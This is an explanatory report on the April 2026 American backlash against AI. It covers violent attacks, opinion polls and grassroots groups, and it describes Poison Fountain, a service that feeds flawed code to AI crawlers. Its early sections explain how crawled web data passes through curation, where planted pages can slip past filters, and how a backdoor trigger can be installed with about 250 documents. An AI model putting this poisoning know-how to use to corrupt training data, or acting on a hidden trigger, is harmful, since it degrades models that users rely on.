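# The anti-AI backlash and the data poisoning movement of April 2026

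## April 2026 in outline, and how language models get their data

The anti-AI backlash is broad popular opposition to artificial intelligence and the companies that build it, and it is strongest in the United States. Data poisoning is the practice of deliberately putting false, flawed or manipulated material into the data an AI model learns from. Poison Fountain, a web service that appeared around the start of 2026, turned data poisoning into a protest campaign. It generates flawed code and text and offers them to the programs that gather training data for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

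Opposition to AI and sabotage of it both began before April 2026, but that month attackers struck the homes of a local politician and a chief executive within five days of each other, and national outlets described separate local disputes as one growing movement. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out at the time that a broad and much less extreme hostility had been building for years. Also in April, researchers at an Australian university asked whether data poisoning could be a form of civil disobedience.

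### The month in order

Shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday, April 6, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had backed a data center, a building full of the computers that run AI and other online services. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* implies that the shooting happened on April 7, but WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026), a local radio report published on the day of the shooting, confirms that it was April 6.

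At about 4 a.m. on Friday, April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, setting an outer gate on fire. Authorities charged a 20-year-old Texan who, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), had written about the danger AI poses to humanity.

Stanford University published its AI Index, an annual review of the field, on Monday, April 13. In *Inside the AI Index*, Lynch (2026) described the United States as warier of AI than other countries. The New Republic highlighted that 73 percent of experts, but only 23 percent of the public, expected AI to be good for jobs in the long run.

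On April 15 The Conversation (2026), a site where academics write for general readers, published the article on civil disobedience. Its three authors work at Monash University in sociology, data science and criminology. In the version that Stuff republished, they argue that poisoning may be ethical where AI companies damage people's rights with the state's approval, but warn that it could hurt people who trust chatbots too much.

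Around April 20, Poison Fountain's Reddit forum, r/PoisonFountain, was gaining readers through blogs. On the evening of the 20th, speckx posted a blogger's admiring account of the forum to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (speckx, *AI Resistance*, 2026). The reception was mixed. One commenter, tptacek, thought the blogger was "a bit starstruck" by a small, committed group, and expected such groups to exist for the next 30 years whatever happened. tptacek was much more interested in the technical question of whether anyone can reliably poison a model than in the politics.

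The service was only a few months old. Futurism, following a report in the technology publication The Register, dated the launch to early January 2026 and repeated a source's claim that the people behind the service work for major American AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility to AI and the actions it leads to, dates the launch to December 2025.

The two articles that did most to give the month its name came last. The New Republic's piece describes "a rapidly growing populist backlash". It appeared after April 13, since it cites the AI Index, and no later than April 25, when Hacker News readers were arguing about it on frontpage, a mirror of that site. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026), in The New York Times, covers a pastor, a musician and a farming couple who had all turned to activism for the first time. Its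 web address, reproduced in PulseAugur's *US citizens demand AI regulation amid growing backlash across the country*, includes the date April 27.

### From web page to training set

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. It downloads a page, follows its links to other pages, and repeats the process across millions of sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists some ways site owners can keep crawlers out: robots.txt (a file that tells crawlers where they may not go), limits on how many requests one internet address can make, and legal agreements. The robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore.

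AI companies run their own crawlers, but much of their text also comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls the web and keeps a public archive of billions of pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, names it as one of the main sources. Developers then add more selective material, such as open code repositories and digitized books. *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that three widely used text collections, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, all draw on Common Crawl, so a page that the archive captures once can end up in any of them.

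Raw crawled pages make poor training material because they contain menus and advertisements, and an enormous number are duplicates. Curation turns them into a dataset by filtering them and removing the duplicates, and *CuraWeb* (2026) shows how much this can remove. It extracted the main text of each page in Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024 and kept the pages that an automatic classifier rated as English with a confidence above 0.5. It then computed a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and kept one document per hash. That step alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced the number to 39.1 billion, about 21 percent of the total before duplicates were removed, and further selection followed.

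*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar process for an openly documented language model. The process began with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents, used a stricter threshold for English (0.65), and applied rules for spotting questionable sentences. A filter on web addresses removed 2.3 billion documents, a little under 1 percent.

These steps block some attempts to plant bad data but not others. Posting the same page a million times achieves almost nothing, because deduplication keeps only one copy. But checking a page's address, language and uniqueness doesn't show whether its claims are true or its code works. A fluent English page of subtly broken code, on a site that isn't blacklisted, would pass all three checks, though a later quality filter might still catch it.

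Outsiders can follow curation in this detail only when developers publish it. Lynch reports that the largest companies increasingly withhold their training code and dataset sizes, and the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40 in a year. So for most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether a given page is in the training data.

### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

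A language model processes text as tokens rather than as letters or whole words. A token averages about four characters of English, so a 2,000-character page is roughly 500 tokens. Developers also measure training data in tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a total of 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3, a small model by current standards.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was only 0.01. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller, then repeats the process through the rest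 of the data. The model learns grammar, facts and how to program because these all help it predict text. It also learns errors, because predicting a mistake that appears on many pages lowers the penalty.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, says that this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and general language ability. The developers trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, or some 32,000 characters, and after testing different mixtures they chose one made up heavily of web text. But about 10 trillion of their tokens were synthetic, meaning that software had generated the text for training.

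In post-training, developers tune the pretrained model on chosen examples or reward it for good answers. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, for instance to teach the model to handle longer documents. Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, took 13.3 days, with 8.6 days spent learning from examples and 4.7 learning from rewards. Developers have much more control over post-training data than over a crawl of the open web, so a campaign that works by publishing web pages has to aim mainly at pretraining.

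Such a campaign also cannot have an immediate effect, because every model has a data cutoff, the date on which its developers stopped collecting text. A flawed page that went online in April 2026 could not affect the training of any model whose cutoff had passed, including the chatbots people were using that month.

### Data poisoning and its two aims

*What is AI poisoning?* (Mirjalili, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to teach a model that eating lettuce cures cancer. They fill free web pages with the claim, a crawler copies the pages, and the model learns the claim in training. In retrieval, by contrast, a chatbot looks up a web page as it answers a question. A false page then affects that answer but does not change the model.

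Someone who wants to poison training data does not always need their own website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and detected comment sections, where strangers may be able to add text, on 3.4 percent of them. The Monash researchers also count joking on Reddit and editing Wikipedia as data poisoning, which stretches the term unless the person intends to mislead a model.

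Poisoners may aim for a backdoor or for general degradation. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might answer everyone normally but refuse to help when a question contains a certain keyword. A researcher whom Fortune (2025) interviewed feared that someone could use this against speakers of a particular language. General degradation, which is Poison Fountain's aim, is a loss of quality across a model's ordinary answers, with no trigger needed. For example, a model that has learned from a lot of subtly broken code might write buggier programs for all its users.

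Coverage in 2026 often blurred these two aims. According to the Monash article, for example, 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of AI models of any size. The figure comes from an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor. Hackaday's 2025 report on the experiment had a similarly sweeping headline, *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM*. The result makes it plausible that a few people could install a hidden reaction to a rare phrase, but it gives no reason to think that 250 bad web pages would make a model worse at its everyday work.

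### What the backlash and the poisoners had in common

Most of the backlash had nothing to do with data poisoning. Mickle's article never mentions it. The people in the article worried about a marriage damaged by an AI companion, songs made from copyrighted music, and the water under a farm. They responded with church talks, petitions, a lawsuit and an election campaign. Nolan's overview of the causes covers jobs, the environment, warfare and psychological harm, but doesn't mention sabotage either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did find sabotage, but not much of it. It counts 151 data-poisoning actions and another 64 involving crawler tarpits, software that traps a crawler in an endless series of generated pages.

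The stated motives differ as well. Poison Fountain begins its statement of purpose by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist known for warning that AI may threaten humanity. Hacker News users quoted the statement in the January thread *Poison Fountain*. Few of the people Mickle met talked about AI as a threat to humanity, and an Arizona environmental campaigner was surprised to hear that the industry called people like her "doomers".

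The two did share a distrust of AI companies. Mickle's critics disagreed about nearly everything else, but all suspected the companies of caring more about profit than about the effect on ordinary people. Some readers in the January thread saw poisoning as a penalty for firms that take people's writing without paying for it. Some people in the industry also saw trust as the problem. Willison (2026) quotes an AI leader who denied that warnings about the technology's dangers had turned the public against it and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with causes that go back decades.

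## What surveys show about public opinion of AI, and why it soured

The New Republic's article on the backlash opens with the two April attacks. These can't show what a country thinks, so the article's argument depends on the survey figures that follow and its explanation of them.

The New Republic traces the backlash to years in which executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic publicly alternated between warning that AI would kill everybody and warning that it would take their jobs. Over the same period, food, housing and gasoline were getting more expensive and new graduates were struggling to find work. Meanwhile the companies wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and data centers that push up local electricity bills. The New Republic argues that people might have accepted all this in return for some clear benefit, but finds the evidence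 for one weak. It also distrusts the industry's conciliatory proposals. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give all Americans a share in AI's growth, yet its president, Greg Brockman, had put millions into a political group that opposes state regulation of AI.

### Where the numbers came from

The magazine got the gap between experts and the public on jobs, 73 percent against 23, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but the Pew Research Center collected the data in 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults on August 12–18 and 1,013 AI experts between August 14 and October 31. It defined experts as people in the US who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and whose work involved AI. The numbers were about 20 months old when they made news in April 2026, so they can't show that opinion had changed lately.

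Pew asked whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years on "how people do their jobs", which concerns the work itself. The New Republic implies that the question was about the number of jobs. When Pew did ask about that, 64 percent of the public expected fewer jobs and 5 percent expected more, while 39 percent of experts expected fewer and 19 percent expected more. The magazine correctly reports the gap on the economy, where 69 percent of experts and 21 percent of the public expected a positive effect. The two groups hardly differed on elections, because very few people in either expected AI to help.

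The Gen Z figures are more reliable. They come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a web survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 that ran from February 24 to March 4, 2026. The New Republic dates its release to March, but the press release announcing it, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), is dated April 9. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me" and ended with an emotion. In a year, the share who agreed that they felt excited fell from 36 to 22 percent, and the share who agreed that they felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent. The earlier round, Gallup's *How American Youth View AI*, covered nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28, but a one-year shift in the age range is unlikely to explain changes that large.

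The New Republic left out the two most common feelings, though, which were curiosity, at 49 percent, and anxiety, at 42 percent. Anxiety had hardly changed since 2025. Young people who never used AI were much more likely to say it made them angry (59 percent) than daily users were (18 percent). Using AI may make people like it more, or people who are angry about it may avoid it, and the survey can't be used to tell which. Even among daily users, however, excitement fell by 18 points in the year.

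The claim that the AI industry is less popular than Donald Trump or ICE (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations) is the weakest of the set. It goes back to an NBC News (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from February 27 to March 3. Pollsters asked how positive or negative voters felt about a list of people, groups and things, which included "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence" but not the AI industry.

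Twenty-six percent of voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative, a net score of −20. Trump scored −12, ICE −18 and the Democratic Party −22. The 2-point gap between AI and ICE means little because the poll's margin of error was 3.1 points. Net scores also don't show how strongly people feel. More voters disliked ICE (56 percent) than AI, and 47 percent felt "very negative" about ICE, compared with 22 percent for AI. AI scored badly mostly because few people liked it, while 27 percent were neutral.

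Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have helped The New Republic's case most, but the magazine did not use it. Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults on March 19–23, and 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent said more good than harm. Eleven months earlier, 44 percent had said more harm and 38 percent more good. The question was the same both times and offered no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or decline to answer (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend table).

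### What later polls found

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI that recruited their respondents at random, and left out the many polls of people who sign themselves up. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the positive share was much smaller when people could choose a middle answer. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), for example, 52 percent said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

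The table includes two of Pew's several AI surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) draws on the February survey to study both opinion and use. Roser included the other survey, from June.

| Survey and question | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Negative | Positive | In between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues: effect on society over 20 years | Feb 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 40% | 16% | 31% |
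| NBC News: feelings toward AI | Feb 27–Mar 3 | 1,000 registered voters | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: effect on day-to-day life | Mar 19–23 | 1,397 adults | 55% | 34% | not offered |
| Gallup: harm or good | May 4–11 | 3,270 adults | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Pew, in Roser: concerned or excited | Jun 22–28 | 3,488 adults | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The surveys disagree more about the trend. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

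Most of the recent souring seems to have happened between spring 2025 and spring 2026, before or just as newspapers began writing about a backlash. Opinion then held fairly steady. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 53 percent expected more harm than good from AI, almost the same as in March. In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, is the exception, but YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys, the method Roser avoided.

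In the most recent of Roser's surveys, from October 9–13, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults what AI meant for society. Seventeen percent called it "extremely bad" and 2 percent "extremely good".

### Hatred, worry or distrust

People were using AI much more during the same period. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that about a quarter used them every day. Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys, but Quinnipiac University's polls also found an increase. The share of respondents who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026.

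People can find AI useful and still expect it to do harm, so its growing use is consistent with the negative polls. Many also distrust the AI they use. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21 percent of respondents thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time.

Hatred of AI is a minority view. The nearest measures of it are the 22 percent of voters who feel very negative about AI, the 17 percent who call it extremely bad, and the 31 percent of young people who say it makes them angry. That is still tens of millions of people, some of them vocal. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that graduation crowds in May booed two speakers, including former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, for praising AI. But people in their late teens and twenties are more negative about AI than the country as a whole, so graduation crowds are a poor guide to public opinion.

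Most adults are worried about AI. In March, 80 percent told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about it. In September, 73 percent were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, though people worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

Distrust of those in charge of AI is about as common. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. About two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

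Most people want more caution. When a September Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for what American companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing over stopping, along with optimism about what AI could do for science.

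Democrats and Republicans share these attitudes, though no longer to the same degree. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Neither party benefits much, because about four in ten adults trust neither of them on AI.

### How the United States compares

Opinion elsewhere is often warmer. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 59 percent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024, while 52 percent of respondents said such products made them nervous. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while those in North America and Europe tended to be less excited and more nervous. Even so, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks had risen since 2022 by 12 percentage points in Germany and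 10 in France.

Americans differed from people in other countries in two ways that bear on the backlash. In the United States, 67 percent expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60 percent of people in countries such as India, Japan and Mexico expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore's share was 81 percent.

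The Ipsos data are a year older than the American polls from spring 2026, so they can't show whether opinion in other countries soured at the same time.

### Why opinion soured

Americans are warier of AI than people in many other countries, and they became warier between 2025 and 2026. Any explanation has to account for both facts, but it can explain the difference between countries well and still explain the change over time badly.

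Critics of the industry and one of its biggest suppliers agree that gloomy predictions did damage. In *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much*, Wilkins quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blaming respected people for spreading a "doomer narrative". In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI companies predicted upheaval partly to impress investors and partly to scare other businesses into buying. Amodei, for example, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within one to five years.

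The timing of Amodei's warning fits the polls fairly well. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, and the share of workers worried about their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent. But Gallup had already found before 2025 that about three-quarters of Americans expected job losses. Amodei was also talking about office work, yet blue-collar workers were about as pessimistic as white-collar workers (73 and 71 percent). People in Singapore and Jakarta could read the same interviews, so the interviews don't easily explain differences in opinion between countries. The executives probably strengthened an existing fear. Whatever its source, the fear of job losses grew a lot in the year when opinion soured, which makes it the best candidate for explaining the change.

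The writer Jasmine Sun attributes the souring to "AI populism", Sun's term for seeing AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". New Savanna's *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026) reproduces part of an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein discussed the idea with Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Klein took it to mean that people feel AI is being forced on them so that investors can recover their money. Bores heard much the same from neighbors, who felt that everything was moving fast and that they had no say. Krugman adds that AI often is forced on people, since some employers require workers to use it and Google put it into search without a way to opt out.

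The polls support half of Sun's definition. An overwhelming majority distrust the elite it describes, but most people want AI slowed down and regulated, and fewer want it stopped. Being forced to use AI doesn't explain the pattern of anger among young people either, since the angriest are those who never use it.

Amodei, the AI leader who called the problem a crisis of trust in a reply that Willison reproduced on August 16, 2026, sees AI as just the latest target of an old suspicion. Amodei has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears AI executives of most of the blame, but there is good evidence for it. When NBC News asked whether the economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me", 34 percent agreed in 2002 and 59 percent in March 2026. Krugman cites Pew surveys in which 71 percent of Americans said in 2015 that tech companies had a positive effect on the country.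 In those surveys, that goodwill was gone by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

People had already lost trust in technology companies when AI arrived. That helps explain why they received it coolly, but not why their opinion of it later worsened. The NBC figure was already 57 percent in September 2022. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent between 2025 and 2026, but it was still higher than in 2023.

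Krugman also attributes some of the hostility to concentrated wealth, because people link AI with the billionaires who promote it and expect it to make those billionaires even richer. If he is right, people with less money should be less keen on AI, and they are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, 52 percent of people in households earning over $200,000 were excited about AI, against 29 percent of those in households earning under $50,000. A year earlier, 60 percent of the richest group expected AI to do them more good than harm, compared with 38 percent of all adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). But concern hardly varied with income in the 2026 survey, at 79 percent in the lowest income group and 76 percent in the highest. Wealthier people may also differ in other ways that matter, such as education and the kind of work they do.

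Nilay Patel, a technology journalist whose essay Willison recommended in April, thinks most people don't want their lives automated. Some responses to Quinnipiac's poll are consistent with this. Eighty percent of respondents would refuse a job with an AI supervisor, and 81 percent would want both a human and AI to read medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate. But people probably had this preference before 2025, so it too explains the level of hostility better than the increase.

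### Costs, benefits and two productivity studies

The last explanation, The New Republic's own, is that people pay for AI and see little in return. As evidence, the magazine says that 80 percent of companies actively using AI reported no effect on productivity and that 95 percent of corporate pilot programs brought no return.

*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI. More than 80 percent said it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years, though the paper's summary gives that figure as a share of firms, not of firms that use AI. The survey recorded executives' beliefs about productivity rather than measuring it,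 and the three years included a long period when many firms barely used AI. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

A small effect is about what one should expect, given how few of their hours workers spend using AI. Gallup cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers spent 5.7 percent of their hours using generative AI in 2025, up from 4.1 percent. If AI made those hours 20 percent more productive, the overall gain would be about 1.1 percent (0.057 × 0.20), which a chief executive could easily miss.

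The second number is much weaker. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT that drew on interviews with 52 organizations, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 5 percent that succeeded were organizations that had taken a specialized AI tool beyond the pilot stage and could show a measurable effect. Critics objected to the small sample and the strict test, which counted a project as a failure if it saved time but had not yet affected the accounts. General chatbots did far better in the same report. About 40 percent of organizations had deployed one, and many employees used their own accounts at work without official approval. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, the kind of system the report recommended as the solution. The "zero return" finding mostly reflects an absence of measured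 returns in the first half of 2025.

The New Republic also cites Han-Chung Lee, a machine-learning engineer who argued that companies' own reports of big gains are unreliable because staff produce them to meet targets for adopting AI. That warning is fair, but it applies only to company reports, and users themselves also report benefits. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30 percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it. Only about half of adults used chatbots, so roughly three in five users said they helped. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's report estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it, or about $500 for each person in the country. That was 54 percent more than a year earlier.

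The benefits of AI are easy to overlook. A whole town can see a data center or a round of layoffs, but neighbors can't see that someone finished a report an hour early. The Pew survey fits this pattern: 40 percent were negative about AI's effect on society and 16 percent positive, compared with 31 percent negative and 23 percent positive about its effect on them personally. Young people, however, have become less sure even of the personal benefits. The share of Gen Z who told Gallup that AI helps them work faster fell by 10 points in a year, to 56 percent.

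Amodei came close to accepting this criticism in the August reply that Willison reproduced. He wrote that the most accurate complaint about AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He added that the claim that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people consider deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would win them over.

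## The New York Times's grassroots critics and the groups behind them

The New York Times article of late April 2026 is about how people who worry about AI become campaigners, which polls don't show. In it, Mickle places the pastor, the two musicians and the two farmers in a national movement of parent groups, religious leaders, environmentalists and former activists of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009.

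The article is useful for learning what first upset each of the five people, who helped them, and what they ended up asking for. Their demands don't always match their original complaints. Five people are too few to show how big the movement is, and a reporter looking for first-time activists could probably find some in any year.

### The pastor and the musicians

Michael Grayston, 42, is an evangelical pastor at LifeFamily Church in Austin, Texas. He heard that a friend's relationship with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, had nearly destroyed a marriage. He then hosted an hourlong discussion at the church with the leader of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and became convinced that the technology had a dark side. Since then he has spoken at other churches, helped draft educational materials for other faith leaders, and written an opinion piece for a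 religious news site. The Times quotes him as saying that he does not want the "absolution" of AI, presumably meaning its abolition, but "common-sense regulation".

Jack Gardner, 30, plays bass in Animus Gem, a rock band in Boise, Idaho. He discovered that AI had used copyrighted music to make songs. He and his wife Cathryn, who teaches band at an elementary school, started a local affiliate of PauseAI, a nonprofit that seeks to halt AI development. By April the Boise group had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI. Cathryn Gardner said the city's artists had been especially keen.

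Grayston's demand fits his complaint fairly well, since a legislature could regulate AI companions. The Gardners' case is odder, because a law that made AI companies pay for the music they use would address Jack Gardner's complaint even if AI development continued at full speed. A halt to development would stop companies from building stronger models but could leave the ones that already write songs in use. Mickle's article doesn't explain why the couple chose PauseAI. They may have come to share its wider fears, or it may simply have been the group available to join.

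### The data center in Wolcott

Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, said they didn't know what a data center was until they found out that one had been approved 300 yards from their home. They then learned that it would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day. White County, Indiana's *Election Summary Report* (2026) lists 16,825 registered voters, so the data center would use about 240 gallons a day for every voter in the county. Bart Snyder, 59, feared that it would drain the local aquifers and turn the pond where he fishes into a crater. He sued to stop the project and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it.

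Mickle's article leaves out the county's response, which began six months earlier. On October 20, 2025, White County adopted a moratorium on data centers, to last six months or until the county had updated its rules. *Indiana Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such moratoria in the state, attributes it partly to gaps in the county's zoning and partly to public opposition to the project near Wolcott. Permanent rules followed. Town of Chalmers' *Ordinance 2025 18 Amendment to White County Ordinance A86* (2025), from another town in the county, requires more distance between data centers and property lines and sets requirements for screening, fencing and lighting. By February 2026 the county's zoning ordinance also had requirements for water, noise and emergency response.

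Local opposition had already changed the rules before a national newspaper described it. White County was the second county in Indiana to restrict data centers, according to WFYI (2026). By October, more than half of the state's counties had restrictions, according to *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (Cassel, 2026).

But White County's new rules allow data centers that meet the conditions, while Marshall County, the first to act, banned them permanently in April 2026. New rules may also come too late for a project that already has approval, which may be why the Snyders were still in court in late April, two months after White County's new standards were in place. Officials in DeKalb County, also in Indiana, adopted a moratorium partly because they worried that applicants could secure rights under the old rules before the county wrote new ones.

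The election campaign is harder to judge. White County held its primary on May 5, and about 26 percent of registered voters took part. On the Republican side, one seat for county commissioner and four for the county council were on the ballot, and three of the five had more than one candidate:

| Republican primary, White County | Winner | Loser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioner, District 3 | Jim Bolen, 2,330 votes | Michael R. Smolek, 1,354 |
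| Council, District 2 | Craig Stevenson, 511 | James Annis, 273 |
| Council, District 3 | Judy Feldbusch, 460 | Raymond L. Kramer Jr., 411 |

No Democrat filed for the commissioner's seat or for District 3, so the Republican primary was the main contest in those two races. The official results don't mark incumbents, and Mickle's article doesn't name the three officials, so the table can't show whether the Snyders succeeded. Feldbusch's 49-vote win does show how few votes can decide who sits on a county council.

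### The organizations that newcomers find

The Snyders appear in the article without a national organization behind them. Grayston and the Gardners each found an existing one. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which Mickle describes as a local nonprofit dedicated to AI education, provided Grayston with a speaker. PauseAI gave the Gardners a name to organize under and an aim they shared with groups in other cities.

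Mickle writes that Boise is one of 30 active PauseAI groups in cities that the organization expanded to "last year", and that the number was up from five in 2025. The article appeared in April 2026, so "last year" is 2025, and that year seems to have two totals. Mickle most likely means that PauseAI had five groups at some point in 2025 and about 30 by the following spring, but could also mean that all the growth happened within 2025. A later reprint, the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, updates some of the article's other dates but keeps this wording.

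On either reading the number of groups grew sixfold, but PauseAI is still small. If Boise's 10 volunteers are typical, 30 groups would have about 300 volunteers in a country of more than 300 million people. Cathryn Gardner said it had felt like "exponential growth", but growth from such a low base is weak evidence of how large PauseAI can become.

Humans First is a conservative anti-AI group chaired by Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who had only recently taken the post when Mickle's article appeared. The group was originally part of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most likely reason for the split is that conservatives would listen more readily to a fellow conservative.

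Kremer told Mickle that the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation had drawn her in, reasons that have little to do with extinction. Recent jury verdicts supported her concern about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that had harmed a young user, and the companies had to pay $6 million. Their combined profit is more than $50 billion a quarter, or $6 million about every 16 minutes. In a separate trial, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from sexual predators. To someone who thinks lawmakers left social media alone for too long, AI looks like a chance to regulate a technology in time.

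### Money from people linked to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI disaster is one of the best ways to do that, and they have funded AI safety research and campaigning for years, so a pastor or a bass player who started worrying about AI in 2025 could find organizations already in place.

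Mickle reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, have funded some of these established groups. The article doesn't call either man an effective altruist or say which groups they fund or how much they give. It reports that PauseAI gets some of its funding from effective altruists, and that the Alliance for Secure AI Action receives donations from some individuals with ties to the movement. It links Humans First to the movement indirectly, through ties that the Center for AI Safety has had.

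The article doesn't establish whether donors control what the groups ask for, because it gives no budgets and doesn't describe any conditions attached to the money. Both Grayston and the Gardners had complaints before they joined forces with anyone, so donors didn't create those complaints. But an organization with such donors did help turn Grayston's worry about one marriage into a conviction about AI in general. The Snyders are the weakest example of a donor-driven backlash, because Bart Snyder funded the election campaign himself.

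The money could cause trouble later, because donors and members want different things. Someone who gives to prevent a catastrophe might be content with strict safety testing of the most powerful models. Such testing wouldn't help musicians whose work trained a song generator, or a farmer worried about a pond.

### "Doomers", "NIMBYs" and "Luddites"

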